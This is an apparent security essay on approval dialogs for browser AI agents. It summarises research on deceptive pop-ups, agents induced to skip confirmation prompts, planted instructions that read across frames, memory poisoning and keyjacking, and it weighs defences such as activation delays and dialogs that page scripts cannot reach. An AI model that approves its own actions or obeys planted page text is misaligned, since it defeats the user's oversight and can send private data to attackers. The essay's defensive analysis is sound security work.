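There is a principled case for treating the agent's click as the user's. The W3C Group Note *User Agents* (2026) defines user agents as browsers and "other intermediaries between end-users and the web", and says that each one serves its user. A browser agent seems to fit the definition. When it opens a menu or fills in a form, it acts on the user's behalf, and a website has little reason to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

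The argument fails for approvals, because their purpose is to have a person judge an action before the agent takes it. If the agent can press Allow on its own dialog, the dialog is useless as a safeguard. The same is true of confirmation buttons on websites. A bank's "Are you sure?" page is meant to make the customer reconsider, but an agent may simply click through it to finish the task.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) found that the systems an agent acts on cannot reliably tell its actions from the user's, so their records may not show which of them acted when something goes wrong. In the lease example, mail.example would record only that the account holder pressed Send, whether it was the user or the agent.

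### Proposals to label agent input or keep agents out

The most developed proposal, WebMCP, gives agents a separate way to interact with the page. *AI agents and the web* (Brosset, 2025) introduced an early version in which the user works through the browser's normal interface while the agent communicates through a component built into the browser. Google later moved WebMCP into an origin trial with Chrome 149, a public test that websites can join. *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (InfoQ, 2026) explains that a site can offer the agent both functions and ordinary forms as tools.

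According to Chrome for Developers' *Declarative API*, the proposal adds a flag, agentInvoked, to the event that reports a form's submission. The flag is true when an AI agent triggered the submission, so the site can respond differently, for example by asking for another confirmation. According to the same documentation, the user must click Submit unless the site opts in to automatic submission.

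If mail.example offered its compose form in this way, the agent could fill in the landlord's address and leave the final click to the user. The rule holds only if the agent can't also simulate that click. A browser maker can enforce this for its own built-in agent, since the browser generates the agent's input and can identify it. Enforcement would be harder for a separate program that controls the browser through an automation interface. The label also helps only sites that read it, and the documentation describes it for form submissions, not for clicks in general.

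Browser makers disagree about whether agents should have their own way to act on web pages. In an August 2026 standards discussion, Farolino, who works on Chrome, wrote that Google and Microsoft had found WebMCP gave users a far better experience than simulated clicks, and that Mozilla supported its script-based part. He cited developers' studies in which tools were three to eight times cheaper and four to five times faster. These figures are about efficiency and don't show that users have better control over what the agent does.

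The WebKit team objected, arguing that sites should improve the descriptions already built into their pages, which serve users, assistive technology and agents alike (quoted in Hidde, *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*). The team also pointed out that nothing guarantees a tool does what its description claims. Goren (2026), in *Concerns about coherent user-agent experience*, drew on experience in web accessibility to argue that site owners will struggle to keep the agent's version of a page consistent with the user's. Goren also thinks differences in permissions between the two could create security risks.

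These objections are reasonable for ordinary steps. If the agent uses a tool while the user watches the page, the two may expect different things to happen next. But approvals are different because it matters who answered. A shared interface hides who answered, while a separate route at least makes it possible to record. The best arrangement is probably to let the agent prepare the email with tools but make Allow reachable only through the user's route.

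Labeling every agent click would go further, but sites could use the label to turn agents away or offer the agents' users worse terms. A careless implementation might also label a voice-control program as an agent, which would reveal that the user has a disability.

An agent's maker can stop the agent from answering approval dialogs without waiting for a standard. The agent's software generates every click the agent makes, so it can refuse to send one to an approval dialog, and it can reject any "yes" that its own input produced. Jones and colleagues blame part of the problem on agents that do not track where input came from. Tracking this inside the agent's software is easier than persuading every website to read a new flag. These checks are harder for an agent that controls the whole desktop and clicks by screen position, because the software has to determine which window is under the pointer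 at each click. They also do not stop another company's agent on the same computer from pressing the button.

### Agents misled by what is on the screen

Another reason to keep agents away from approval dialogs is that researchers have repeatedly found agents clicking things that they should have ignored, or that were no longer where the agents last saw them.

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, placed deceptive pop-ups on the screen while agents carried out easy tasks, 50 on a desktop and 72 on websites. They tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present. The share of tasks completed fell by 47%, or from about 35% to about 18% when calculated from the published results. The test environment ignored clicks on pop-ups,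 so the drop does not include damage a real malicious page might have done.

Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. The researchers assume that the agents could not distinguish a pop-up from the rest of the screen. In the main tests, the attacker was also assumed to know what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess, the click rate fell to about a third. The models tested are now old, so the 86% should not be taken as the rate for current agents. The study is still a useful warning about this defence, because it is easy and tempting to add a line to the prompt telling an agent to leave approval dialogs alone.

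Jones and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied working products rather than a test set. They focused on OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a browser, and tried the same attacks on several other agents that they do not describe in detail. The attacker could control web content but not the agent's platform. In one of three case studies, misleading overlays led the agent to misjudge what it was clicking. The researchers attribute this partly to agents that plan from a still image of the screen and do not check that a button does what its label suggests. They also found that an agent could be induced to skip its confirmation prompts, and they call such prompts "probabilistic and fragile". Case studies like these show that a failure can happen in a real product, but not how often it does.

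An agent can also read the screen correctly and still click the wrong thing, because the page may change during the seconds it spends working out what to do. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It is an old problem in operating systems, where a program might check one file and then open another because somebody swapped them in between.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial web pages and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout, some changed a value such as a price, and some let a code or session expire. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and most failed on all three. Agents that identified a button by its place in the page's structure often handled layout changes, but agents that clicked a screen position did not. Neither method helped when the button stayed in place and the price beside it went up. In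 the lease example, the Send button would stay in place while the address above it changed.

Their defence monitors the page from the moment the agent looks at it. Just before the click, the software checks for any changes to the page's structure, text or layout, and if it finds one, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the dangerous period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The researchers report that it substantially reduced unintended actions. But webmail pages change all the time. If a new message arrived in the inbox while the agent was preparing to send the lease, the software might cancel a safe action, and a user who sees many such alerts may stop reading them.

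Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between looking and clicking for a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds across ten varied desktop tasks, ranging from about 3 to 13 seconds. It averaged 4.06 seconds in 45 trials where the agent had to press a button to place an order.

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first, both around the target and across the whole screen. It also checks for suspicious new windows. It stopped the agent in all 180 trials in which something visible had changed and added less than 0.1 seconds to each action. In 30 trials without an attack, it raised no false alarms.

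The 180 trials cover only 12 situations, each repeated 15 times. The 30 clean trials produced no false alarms, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would mean many interruptions in a working day.

The defence did much worse when the page changed but looked the same. In 45 such trials it raised the alarm once, and Xu attributes that alarm to unrelated movement on the screen. Two other models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, gave much the same result.

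Comparing screenshots is an especially poor defence for approval dialogs in web pages, because a script can change how the page behaves without changing how it looks. Such a script can't cover the screen with a new window, which generally requires a program running on the user's computer.

Waiting for approval also lengthens the delay. If the user takes 20 seconds to answer the dialog, the draft can change during that time as well as while the agent is thinking. The agent would need to check the draft again after the user clicks Allow and compare it with the dialog's description. Xu proposes adding a check of the page's structure, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues built, but neither study tests the two methods together.

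## Drawing the approval dialog where page scripts cannot reach it

If an attacker's script runs in the page that shows the approval dialog, it can bypass checks on clicks and messages, or reword the question so that the user's own click approves something else.

On this view, no check inside the page is safe, so the agent's maker has to put the dialog outside it. Doing so helps most against a script in the page where the user chats with the agent, because a script in mail.example can already send email without the agent.

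### Five places for a dialog

The table shows what a script in the web page can do to a dialog, and what another browser extension can do if it has permission to change that page.

| Where the dialog appears | Who can read it | Who can press its buttons | Who can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An element of the web page | Both | Both | Both |
| A frame in the page, from a separate origin | Only an extension that also has access to the frame's site | Only an extension that also has access to the frame's site | Both |
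| The side panel of the agent's extension | Neither | Neither, if the agent's extension checks who sends it commands | Neither, from inside the page |
| Browser-owned interface | Neither | Neither | Neither, if the browser's maker has guarded against it |
| An operating-system prompt | Neither | Neither | Neither, from inside the page |

Imitation is possible in all five cases, because a script can always draw a picture of a dialog inside the web page.

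WebMCP, the draft interface for offering site functions to agents, currently leaves the approval dialog to the page. According to MCPcat's developer guide *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction*, the site's confirmation code runs in the page and can show anything from a custom box to the browser's built-in confirm() dialog. The browser draws the confirm() box, but the page writes the question and receives the answer. A script in the page could report a "yes" without showing the box, so the built-in dialog is hardly safer than a custom one.

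If the approval dialog is in a frame from a separate origin, the same-origin policy prevents the surrounding page's scripts from accessing the question and the buttons. The page can still control the frame's position and size, and what covers it.

A page cannot draw over an approval dialog in the side panel, because it cannot draw outside its own area. The panel's weak point is the message channel behind it, as in the ClaudeBleed case.

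An operating-system prompt is the most isolated from the page, though another program on the computer may still be able to cover it or press its buttons. The operating system also does not interpret the email. It displays wording that the agent's software supplies, so if that software has misread the draft, the prompt will be wrong too.

### Why covering a dialog is worse than copying it

Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, a guide for people who design Chrome's prompts and panels, calls the boundary between browser interface and page content the "line of death". Trustworthy prompts should appear above this line, or at least overlap it or be attached to something above it. A page can copy a prompt that overlaps the toolbar, but the copy can't extend past the top of the page into the toolbar.

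For many kinds of prompt, the Chromium project considers covering part of a real prompt more dangerous than imitating one. If a site draws a fake permission prompt and the user clicks Allow, the browser grants nothing, because the fake is not connected to the permission system. But if an attacker covers the site's name in a real prompt with another name, clicking Allow grants the permission to the wrong site.

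Suppose a script draws a fake dialog in a web page asking whether to email the lease to the landlord. A click on it doesn't reach the agent's software, so the software sends nothing. If the script could instead draw over part of the real dialog, it might cover an attacker's address with the landlord's, and the user's approval would send the lease to the attacker.

The comparison holds only for prompts that grant something. Chromium also warns that imitation can leak sensitive data, and if a user types a password into a fake dialog, the page receives it. Even a click on a harmless-looking fake gives user activation to the page.

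Full-screen mode weakens the boundary because the page fills the whole screen. Chrome shows a small notice explaining how to exit. According to Chromium, an attacker who could cover that notice would be very powerful, because no trustworthy pixels would remain on the screen.

The Chromium project acknowledges that users do not understand the boundary between the browser's interface and page content well. Its research found that users rely less on a prompt's position than on familiarity and visual cues such as logos and account names. Those are poor grounds for trust, since any page can copy a logo and a script in the webmail page can probably read the account name.

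Moving the dialog into the browser's interface still helps, because a script cannot press a button there, whether or not the user knows where the page ends. But an agent's maker cannot assume that users will notice when a dialog appears in the wrong place. Chromium advises reusing familiar designs, and sometimes avoiding a new prompt by sending the user to Settings or to an ordinary page in a tab. It also prefers warnings to reassuring signs, because attackers have less reason to copy a warning. Attackers would be quick to copy a badge that marked an agent's dialog as genuine.

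The Chromium project also acknowledges that it has not dealt systematically with clickjacking against the browser's own interface, many parts of which remain vulnerable. A page that can get the user to click a particular spot at a particular moment may be able to make a real prompt appear there just in time to receive the click.

### Untrusted text in a trusted dialog

People often suggest that Chromium's permission prompts include the site's explanation of why it wants the permission. Chromium refuses, because a dishonest site would write whatever persuades the user to agree. It generally keeps text that an attacker could control out of the browser's interface. Where such text has to appear, Chromium limits it and makes clear that it did not come from the browser.

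Chromium's *actor webui.mojom* (2025), a file from the browser's source code, defines one type of agent dialog request that has no field for text from the page. Chrome uses it to ask the user to confirm a visit to a site. The request contains the site's origin and whether the site is on a blocklist. The reply is yes or no, or an error if the panel was not ready or a newer request replaced the old one.

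A dialog about an email has to show the recipient's address and the name of any attached file, because the user needs both to decide. An example is "Send this email to landlord@homes.example with lease.pdf attached?" An attacker may have chosen the address or the file name. A file name can be long enough to push the address out of view, or it can read like a message from the browser.

An agent can probably come closest to Chromium's rule if its maker writes a fixed question and the software puts the address and file name in separate labelled fields beneath it. The full address stays visible however long the other fields are. Chromium asks designers to plan for text of unexpected length and unusual characters, and to take special care with web addresses. The same care makes sense for email addresses.

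The agent's summary is also untrusted, because the model wrote it after reading the webmail page. The software should therefore copy the address directly from the draft rather than ask the model to describe it. A script that controls the page could still show the software a false draft.

Parker describes how Chrome addresses a similar problem with a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto the agent's proposed actions. The critic receives only brief data about each action, never unfiltered web content, so a page cannot mislead it directly. A component with the same restricted input could write the explanatory part of a dialog, although it would have less information about why the agent proposed the action.

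Another option is to show the user a preview of the exact text that goes to the model, which would reveal instructions hidden from the user's view. The security company Trail of Bits suggests this in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, but concedes that people are unlikely to read long documents carefully and may accept them blindly, which it calls "security theater". It expects previews to work better for short content. For the lease, that favours a dialog in which the user checks one address and one file name and can click to see the full message.

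### SecureSign, a wallet that frames the website

Designers of cryptocurrency wallets have a similar problem. A wallet controls the secret key that authorises payments, and a website requests a payment by sending it to the wallet to be signed. The user has to approve the payment in a dialog that the website cannot alter. On desktop computers, the wallet is usually a browser extension with its own approval window. Some phone wallets instead place the dialog in a frame inside the website.

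Ji and Kong (2025), in *SecureSign*, propose turning this arrangement inside out. The wallet is a web app called Refract Passport, which the user installs on the phone's home screen. The website runs in a frame inside Passport, and a payment goes through these steps:

1. The website sends Passport a payment request with its registered identifier.
2. Passport compares the website's origin with the domain registered for that identifier and rejects a mismatch before it shows any dialog.
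3. Passport works out the amount and recipient from the transaction itself and ignores the website's description.
4. Passport shows the dialog outside the website's frame, with the website's name, logo and domain taken from Passport's own register.
5. If the user approves, Passport arranges the signature and returns the result to the website.

Ji and Kong conclude that the design is immune to clickjacking, but they report no test against a running copy and no user study. Their "attack attempts" are short pieces of sample code, each with an explanation of why the browser would block it. Ji and Kong both work for Refract Labs, which makes the wallet.

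The argument about covering is sound. A page can draw over a frame inside it, but a frame cannot draw outside its own borders, so putting the wallet on the outside gives it control of what the user sees. The argument about scripted clicks is weaker. Ji and Kong rate wallets in frames as vulnerable to such clicks and SecureSign as immune, but the same-origin policy separates wallet from website in both designs. They acknowledge that this policy blocks direct access to a framed wallet, but claim without a working example that scripts can still get through in limited ways.

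They prefer a web app to a separate wallet app because it is more convenient. Drawing on other publications, they estimate that each switch between phone apps loses 10–15% of users. If that figure is even roughly right, a dialog in a separate program is a significant inconvenience, and some users may turn approvals off to avoid it.

Passport is itself a web page, so an attacker who got a script into it would control the dialog. Ji and Kong exclude this attack from their threat model. They also assume that the user recognises Passport's genuine address during the first installation. Installed web apps hide the address bar, so the user no longer sees the address after that. The dialog can show a tick beside the names of audited websites, the kind of reassuring sign Chromium advises against.

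Browser agents could borrow only part of the third step. A payment request has a fixed format, so Passport can decode it without trusting the website. A half-written email in a webmail page has no such format, so the agent's software has to find the recipient's address in the page. The software could work more like Passport if it sent the lease through a direct connection to the mail service, where the recipient and the attachment are separate fields.

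### Agents that read across the boundary

A browser agent can weaken the separation between a page and a frame inside it, because the agent may be able to read and act on both.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), covers seven products: Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, Copilot in Microsoft Edge, Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI mode. In late January and early February 2026, the researchers built test pages containing frames, hidden text and form fields, then manually asked each agent what it could see and do.

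Gemini, Claude, Comet, and Atlas in agent mode read frames from a different origin than the surrounding page. Copilot, Leo, and Firefox did not read any frames. Atlas in agent mode and Claude also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude had the broadest access, since it would run a script on request in both the main page and a frame from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute this to Claude being an extension with permission for every site.

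They then tried to exploit this access. The attack worked in Atlas, where a page obtained content from a frame inside it and a frame obtained content from the page around it. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the necessary access, but the simple instructions planted in the test pages did not work on them.

The tests did not include approval dialogs, but they suggest that a separate-origin frame is a poor place for one if the agent can read inside frames and type or click there. An attacker's script in the surrounding page can't press Allow, but text in that page might persuade the agent to press it. A dialog in the browser's interface avoids this as long as the agent's tools work only on web pages.

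Gemini's result seems to conflict with Google's published design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome would keep a list of origins relevant to each task and would not show the model frames from any other origin. He added that the first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may explain the test result, and Google may have made the design stricter since.

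Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded what each agent did, which is not always everything it could do. When an agent refused, they often could not tell whether its software lacked the ability or its model had declined. A cleverer attack might overcome a refusal by the model. The products also change quickly, and Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because the report lacked a complete prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. In the longer term, they want certain sensitive actions reserved for real users through a secure interface, but they doubt that users reliably notice warnings or that frequent prompts make people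 safer.

Their results on memory point to a problem that moving the dialog cannot fix. Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes combined information from pages the user had visited at different times. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that a fictional person named Alice had claimed to like on several different pages. A hostile page could exploit this behaviour to plant a false address for the landlord days before the user asks the agent to send the lease. The dialog would correctly show where the agent was about to send the lease, but only a user who knew the landlord's real address would notice the error.

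Trail of Bits reached similar conclusions after assessing several agentic browsers. It doesn't name them because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has fixed the flaws. It divides the system into four zones of trust: the chat with its history, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It says the root cause of the flaws is that information moves between these zones without enough control. The chat zone takes in text from untrusted pages, which is another reason to keep an approval dialog's wording separate from the conversation.

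Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The software would list the origin of every page and file that enters the chat, treating each file as a separate origin. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty, and only to the listed origin when there was just one. With two or more origins on the list, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

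This would stop most of the attacks in the Washington study, but it would also stop the agent from emailing the lease. If the user gives the agent lease.pdf and the agent then opens mail.example, the list has two entries and the agent can't send anything. Trail of Bits presents the idea as a direction for research. A practical version would need exceptions, and asking the user to approve each one would require the approval dialog again.

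### Where current agents ask

Google and Anthropic both show approvals outside the page the agent is working on. In Chrome, the panel belongs to the browser, but its contents appear to be a web page. According to the source file for Gemini's dialogs, the browser sends a request to a "web client" to show them. Chromium's *Glic web client API* places that client in a webview, a component that displays web content inside another program. Chromium's *glic.mojom*, from version 139, shows that Chrome copies the user's Google sign-in to the webview where necessary.

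Scripts in ordinary tabs still can't reach this client. But the protection depends on Chrome keeping other code out of both the webview and Chrome's own interface, and in CVE-2026-0628 Chrome failed to keep extension code out of the Gemini panel. The published dialog code covers site visits, sign-in and form filling, but it doesn't show how Gemini asks about sending an email.

| Agent | Where it asks | What needs the user's answer |
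|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | In Gemini's panel for site visits and sign-in, with a notice at the top of the browser when a task needs attention; undocumented for sending and submitting | Starting a task, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sensitive financial or health sites, signing in with saved passwords |
| Claude in Chrome | In the extension's side panel, Claude Cowork or Claude Code | Every action or an initial plan under manual approval; in all modes, changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering sensitive information |
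| ChatGPT's cloud browser | In the chat | Access to each new website, and important actions there |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Not checked | Switching to agent mode in order to type into a page; other actions not checked |
| Comet | Not checked | Not checked |
| Copilot in Edge | Not checked | Not checked; it could not act on pages in early 2026 |

The rows for Atlas, Comet and Copilot are based on the Washington tests, which did not cover where dialogs appear. OpenAI, Perplexity or Microsoft may have published something about this even where the entry is "Not checked".

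Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask before taking the actions on its list. Gemini may also leave the user to make the final payment, accept the terms of service or create the account. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes either a confirmation or a handover for purchases and social media posts. In a handover, the user makes the final click in the web page rather than in an approval dialog.

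Anthropic's documents conflict on whether Claude can make purchases. The permissions guide prohibits purchases in every mode, while the store listing says Claude will ask first. One of the two is presumably out of date. According to a separate safety page, Claude asks before opening financial sites.

Neither company explains in its help pages whether the model or a fixed template writes the question in the dialog. Anthropic does say that in its newer panel the user can allow an action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Someone who allows everything on mail.example while the agent is searching for the landlord's address may never see a dialog about sending the lease.

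## Keyboard shortcuts, held keys and activation delays

Moving the approval dialog out of the page stops a page script from pressing Allow, but the user can still press it by accident. If the dialog appears while they are typing, their next key press may answer it before they notice it. That key press is genuine, so it passes an isTrusted check. Keyjacking is an attack that deliberately causes such accidents. Defenders concerned about it argue that real input is not consent if the dialog appeared too late for the user to react.

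### A letter that answered an install dialog

Jesse Ruderman reported the problem privately to Mozilla in 2002 and published it in *Race conditions in security dialogs* (2004). The article describes a page with a captcha that asks the visitor to type "only". When the visitor types the "n", the page tries to install software, and the browser opens a dialog to ask for permission. The visitor's "y" then presses the Yes button. The same trick works with a mouse if the page asks for a double-click, because the first click opens the dialog and the second clicks Yes.

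Ruderman found the weakness in Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera. He devised the attack himself and did not claim that anyone was using it.

Someone who types 60 words a minute, at five characters a word, presses a key every 200 milliseconds (ms). In *Remove redundant install delay*, a request to Mozilla from the time of the Firefox 4 test versions, Kelley estimates that a user needs about 250 ms to perceive a dialog. On those figures, the typist presses the next key before they could notice the dialog, so the visitor in this example has not been careless. Ruderman pointed out that advanced users are the most exposed, because they type and double-click faster than they can react to something unexpected.

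In response, Firefox added an activation delay, a short period after a dialog appears when its buttons ignore input. The Install button stayed disabled for three seconds. Ruderman believed this was the only possible fix other than preventing untrusted pages from opening such a dialog.

In his 2002 report, *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, Ruderman asked for the delay to start when the dialog gains focus, meaning when it starts to receive keyboard input. Otherwise, a site could leave the dialog behind another window until the delay ran out, then bring it forward just as the user was about to click.

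Each new request also needs its own delay. Chancel reported in *Mozilla Firefox for MAC* that a second install dialog appeared with its button already active. A Mozilla engineer found that Firefox seemed to reuse the first dialog, whose countdown had finished before the user cancelled it. An agent that asks for three approvals in a row could easily have the same bug, and a double-click on the first Allow button might then approve the second request too.

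### Why keyboard approval is fragile

An accidental click has to land in a particular place to do harm, but a key press has no position and goes to whatever has the keyboard focus. The code there determines what the key does.

Many dialogs open with one button already selected, and pressing Enter activates it. If that button is Allow, a page can persuade the user to press Enter repeatedly, perhaps in a game, and then trigger the dialog. Chromium therefore advises against preselecting the accept button and wants users to make an explicit choice wherever security or privacy is at stake.

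Single-letter shortcuts are worse because letters turn up in ordinary typing. Suppose the user starts typing another instruction, "you can copy in my flatmate too", while the agent is preparing the lease email. If the dialog appears and takes focus just before the first letter, and Y means yes, the "y" in "you" sends the lease to the landlord.

Key repeat can defeat a delay that works well against single presses. Holding a key down produces a stream of key presses. Alqabandi showed in *Tricking user into accepting PopupNotification prompts through holding down accessKey* that if a page got the user to hold down the shortcut for accepting a Firefox prompt, one of the later presses would arrive after the delay and accept the prompt. A Mozilla engineer wrote that this made the 500 ms delay "completely useless".

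Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 67 by ignoring repeated presses. Alqabandi noted that a user could still accept the prompt by holding one key of the shortcut and tapping the other repeatedly, though this takes much more cooperation from the user.

Firefox once had stronger protection. Its older install dialog made the user wait a full second with the dialog in focus, and restarted the count whenever it lost focus. Mozilla's engineers believed this protection had disappeared years earlier, when someone redesigned the installation process. Agent makers change their side panels often, so they would be wise to keep an automated test that fails if someone removes the delay.

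Keystrokes can also go to a prompt the user can't see. In December 2024, Chromium fixed a flaw that let an extension open a new window in front of a permission prompt while the prompt kept keyboard focus. The user could then grant a permission without seeing the question.

According to a Chromium engineer, the location prompt takes the focus on purpose, so that the user can dismiss it with Escape without clicking on it first. The engineer therefore objected to never letting a prompt take the focus, though that might seem safer. Chromium instead brings the user's last active browser window back to the front. The same engineer had resisted this change because it could interrupt somebody typing in another program.

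Browser makers still find flaws that depend on steering the user's input. Debian's *CVE-2026-2320* describes one that Google fixed in Chrome 145. It let a page imitate part of the interface after an attacker convinced the user to make certain gestures.

### Gesture-jacking and Lawrence's defences

In 2024, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo described an attack in which a held Enter key confirms a transaction on a second site. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender and writes the blog text/plain, calls it gesture-jacking. In *Attacker Techniques*, he considers it more reliable than clickjacking between windows because the attacker doesn't have to position the windows carefully or predict when the user will click. Pop-up blocking does not prevent it, since holding down a key counts as user activation.

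Lawrence recommends making the safe option, such as Deny, the default. The button that allows the dangerous action should stay disabled until the user has released any held keys and a further cooldown of about 500 ms to one second has passed. The cooldown should restart each time the user holds a key, or when the window gains focus or moves. He also wants the software to check that the window is large enough and the button is visible.

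A cooldown and a check that waits for held keys to be released protect against different accidents. A cooldown alone fails if the user holds a key for longer than the cooldown lasts, while a check for held keys doesn't protect against ordinary typing, because the user releases each key almost immediately.

Some approval dialogs, such as the requests in ChatGPT's chat, appear in web pages. For these, Lawrence points to a setting that lets a site stop Chromium-based browsers from automatically scrolling or moving the focus when a link opens the page. Other browsers may not support it.

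He also recommends letting users review and undo their decisions. This would help if a user mistakenly granted a lasting permission, such as one that allows every action on a website, and noticed in time. It would not help with the lease, because the landlord may already have read the email.

### How Chromium decides whether to ignore a click

Chromium implements much of this advice in a small component called InputEventActivationProtector. When someone presses a button in one of Chromium's standard dialogs, *dialog_client_view.cc* first passes the event to this component. If the component flags the press as possibly unintended, the dialog does nothing.

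Chromium's *input_event_activation_protector.cc* (2018) contains the rules. In version 141, the component goes through them in this order:

1. Reject the event if it is a key repeat.
2. Accept an ordinary key press if the dialog has exempted key presses from timing.
3. Reject the event if it came less than one interval after the previous event that the component timed.
4. Reject the event if it came less than one interval after the protected period began.
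5. Accept anything else.

The protected period starts when the dialog becomes visible and restarts when its window moves. It lasts for the computer's double-click time, which Chromium's guidance gives as 500 ms. People can usually change that time in their mouse settings, which also changes how long the protection lasts. People who need longer to double-click probably welcome the longer protection, but those who prefer very fast double-clicks get less protection, most likely without knowing it.

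In this example, the interval is 500 ms, the dialog appears at 0, and the user clicks Allow three times.

| Click at | Time since the dialog appeared | Time since the previous click | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 300 ms | No previous click | Rejected, because the dialog has only just appeared |
| 650 ms | 650 ms | 350 ms | Rejected, because the previous click was too recent |
| 1,300 ms | 1,300 ms | 650 ms | Accepted |

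The click at 650 ms fails only because of the one at 300 ms, even though the component rejected that one too. Someone who clicks every 400 ms will never get through, however long the dialog has been open. This is sensible protection against a page that has the user clicking rapidly in a game, but it could also frustrate an impatient user, who may click faster when the button seems not to work.

If the window had moved at 1,000 ms, the component would have rejected the click at 1,300 ms as well, and the user could not have succeeded before 1,800 ms.

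A dialog's developer can exempt key presses from the activation delay. If they are exempt, a fresh press of Enter at 300 ms is accepted, although a click at the same moment would not be. An older revision of the component did not offer this choice and never applied the delay to ordinary key presses. An agent maker who uses the component should make sure that the approval dialog does not exempt key presses.

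The component can still miss continuous typing, because it examines an event only when that event presses one of the dialog's buttons. Suppose Allow is selected and the user is typing a sentence. The letters don't press a button, so the component doesn't count them as recent input. A space typed 600 ms after the dialog appears can then press Allow, even though the user has been typing without a pause since before it appeared. A better rule would count every key that reaches the dialog.

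Escape does not go through the component, so a user can always back out immediately. When an early version of Mozilla's patch for Firefox disabled the Cancel button along with the others, Ruderman similarly asked for Cancel to stay enabled at all times.

These are the rules as of version 141. Debian already distributes version 151, and Google may have changed some details in between.

### Whether a delay is the right defence

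Some Firefox users hated the delay. In 2004, Ruderman complained that people were setting it to zero and thought it was meant to make everyone read the dialog. One of those users, James Cook, replied that a countdown with no explanation naturally looks like nagging. He suggested adding a line of text saying the delay protects against a double-click attack. Years later, Kelley, who had written an add-on that removed the delay, cited the add-on's popularity as evidence of how annoying people found the delay.

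By then Ruderman had his own doubts, writing in *Replace delay in security dialogs with something else* that the delay might be less secure than he had thought. Users might not be looking at the screen, for example because they were new to typing or a site had asked them to copy a paragraph from a book. On a large or busy screen, they might miss the dialog even though it had focus. A delay of any length protects only users who notice the dialog before the delay ends.

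There is no agreed length for an activation delay. Firefox's install dialog had a delay of three seconds, Mozilla's other security dialogs had two seconds, and the later prompts that Alqabandi tested had half a second. Chromium uses three seconds for full-page warnings and suggests 500 ms for smaller dialogs, and Lawrence recommends between half a second and a second. Neither Chromium nor Lawrence cites an experiment for these figures. Ruderman thought a proper test would be tricky to design because researchers would have to distract people as thoroughly as an attacker would.

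The main alternative to a delay is a second confirmation step. During the original discussion, a Mozilla developer proposed making the user tick a checkbox before installing, and thought this would be less annoying than waiting. Ruderman objected that a page could get around it with a game that had the user press Tab and then the space bar, which would tick the box and press the button. The developer replied that Mozilla should not reject a reasonable 80% solution for being imperfect.

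Kelley made a stronger case for removing the delay. By then, Firefox showed a warning in one part of the screen before it opened the install dialog in another, and few people would click both places by accident. Mozilla declined. It replied that two separate clicks might be enough for people who used only a mouse, but that people who used touch screens or a mouse and keyboard together needed protection too. Mozilla did plan to shorten the delay from two seconds to one.

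The same reply noted that Chrome had its own delay, which on the Mac was an animation. Kelley had not noticed it. He argued that users resent a visible dialog they can't use yet, but not one that slides into place slowly. This argument has some merit, although the animation makes careful readers wait longer before they can start reading.

In Chromium's guidance, the preferred defence is two clicks in two different places, and a delay is the suggested fallback where that is not feasible.

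Other suggestions have drawbacks. Ruderman pointed out that swapping the Yes and No buttons at random would protect the user only half the time. Showing the dialog in a random place does nothing against the keyboard version of the attack. Asking the user to copy out a random string would work, because the attacker cannot know the string in advance. Few people would put up with that for every email, but it might suit a rare and irreversible action, such as deleting an account.

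A delay of up to a second seems easy to justify for an agent's approval dialog. It slows down only users who answer without reading, since checking the landlord's address and the name of the attachment surely takes longer than that. The delay is harder to justify if the agent asks about dozens of trivial steps, because people will then look for a way to turn off the delay or the approvals themselves. A second step makes more sense for broad or irreversible approvals than for each email.

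### Users who cannot use a mouse

The simplest defence against misdirected key presses would be to accept approvals only by mouse. One reader recommended this in the discussion of Ruderman's article, citing Apple's installers, which required a click to accept the licence. Another mentioned that the ZoneAlarm firewall required a click before it would shut down.

Minh Nguyễn replied that such a dialog would be inaccessible to people who can't use a mouse. This objection is decisive for an approval dialog, because someone who uses only a keyboard could give the agent a task but could not approve its actions. They would have to abandon the agent or let it act without asking.

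Supporters of mouse-only approval have a fair point about single keys, but developers can address it without removing keyboard approval. In the same discussion, Robert White suggested that the dialog at least require Alt+Y, or have the user type "yes" and press Enter after a pause. Ruderman later proposed reserving a combination such as Ctrl+Shift+E for installing an extension, since nobody types that in the middle of a sentence. A page could still ask for the combination as part of a game, so the delay is still needed.

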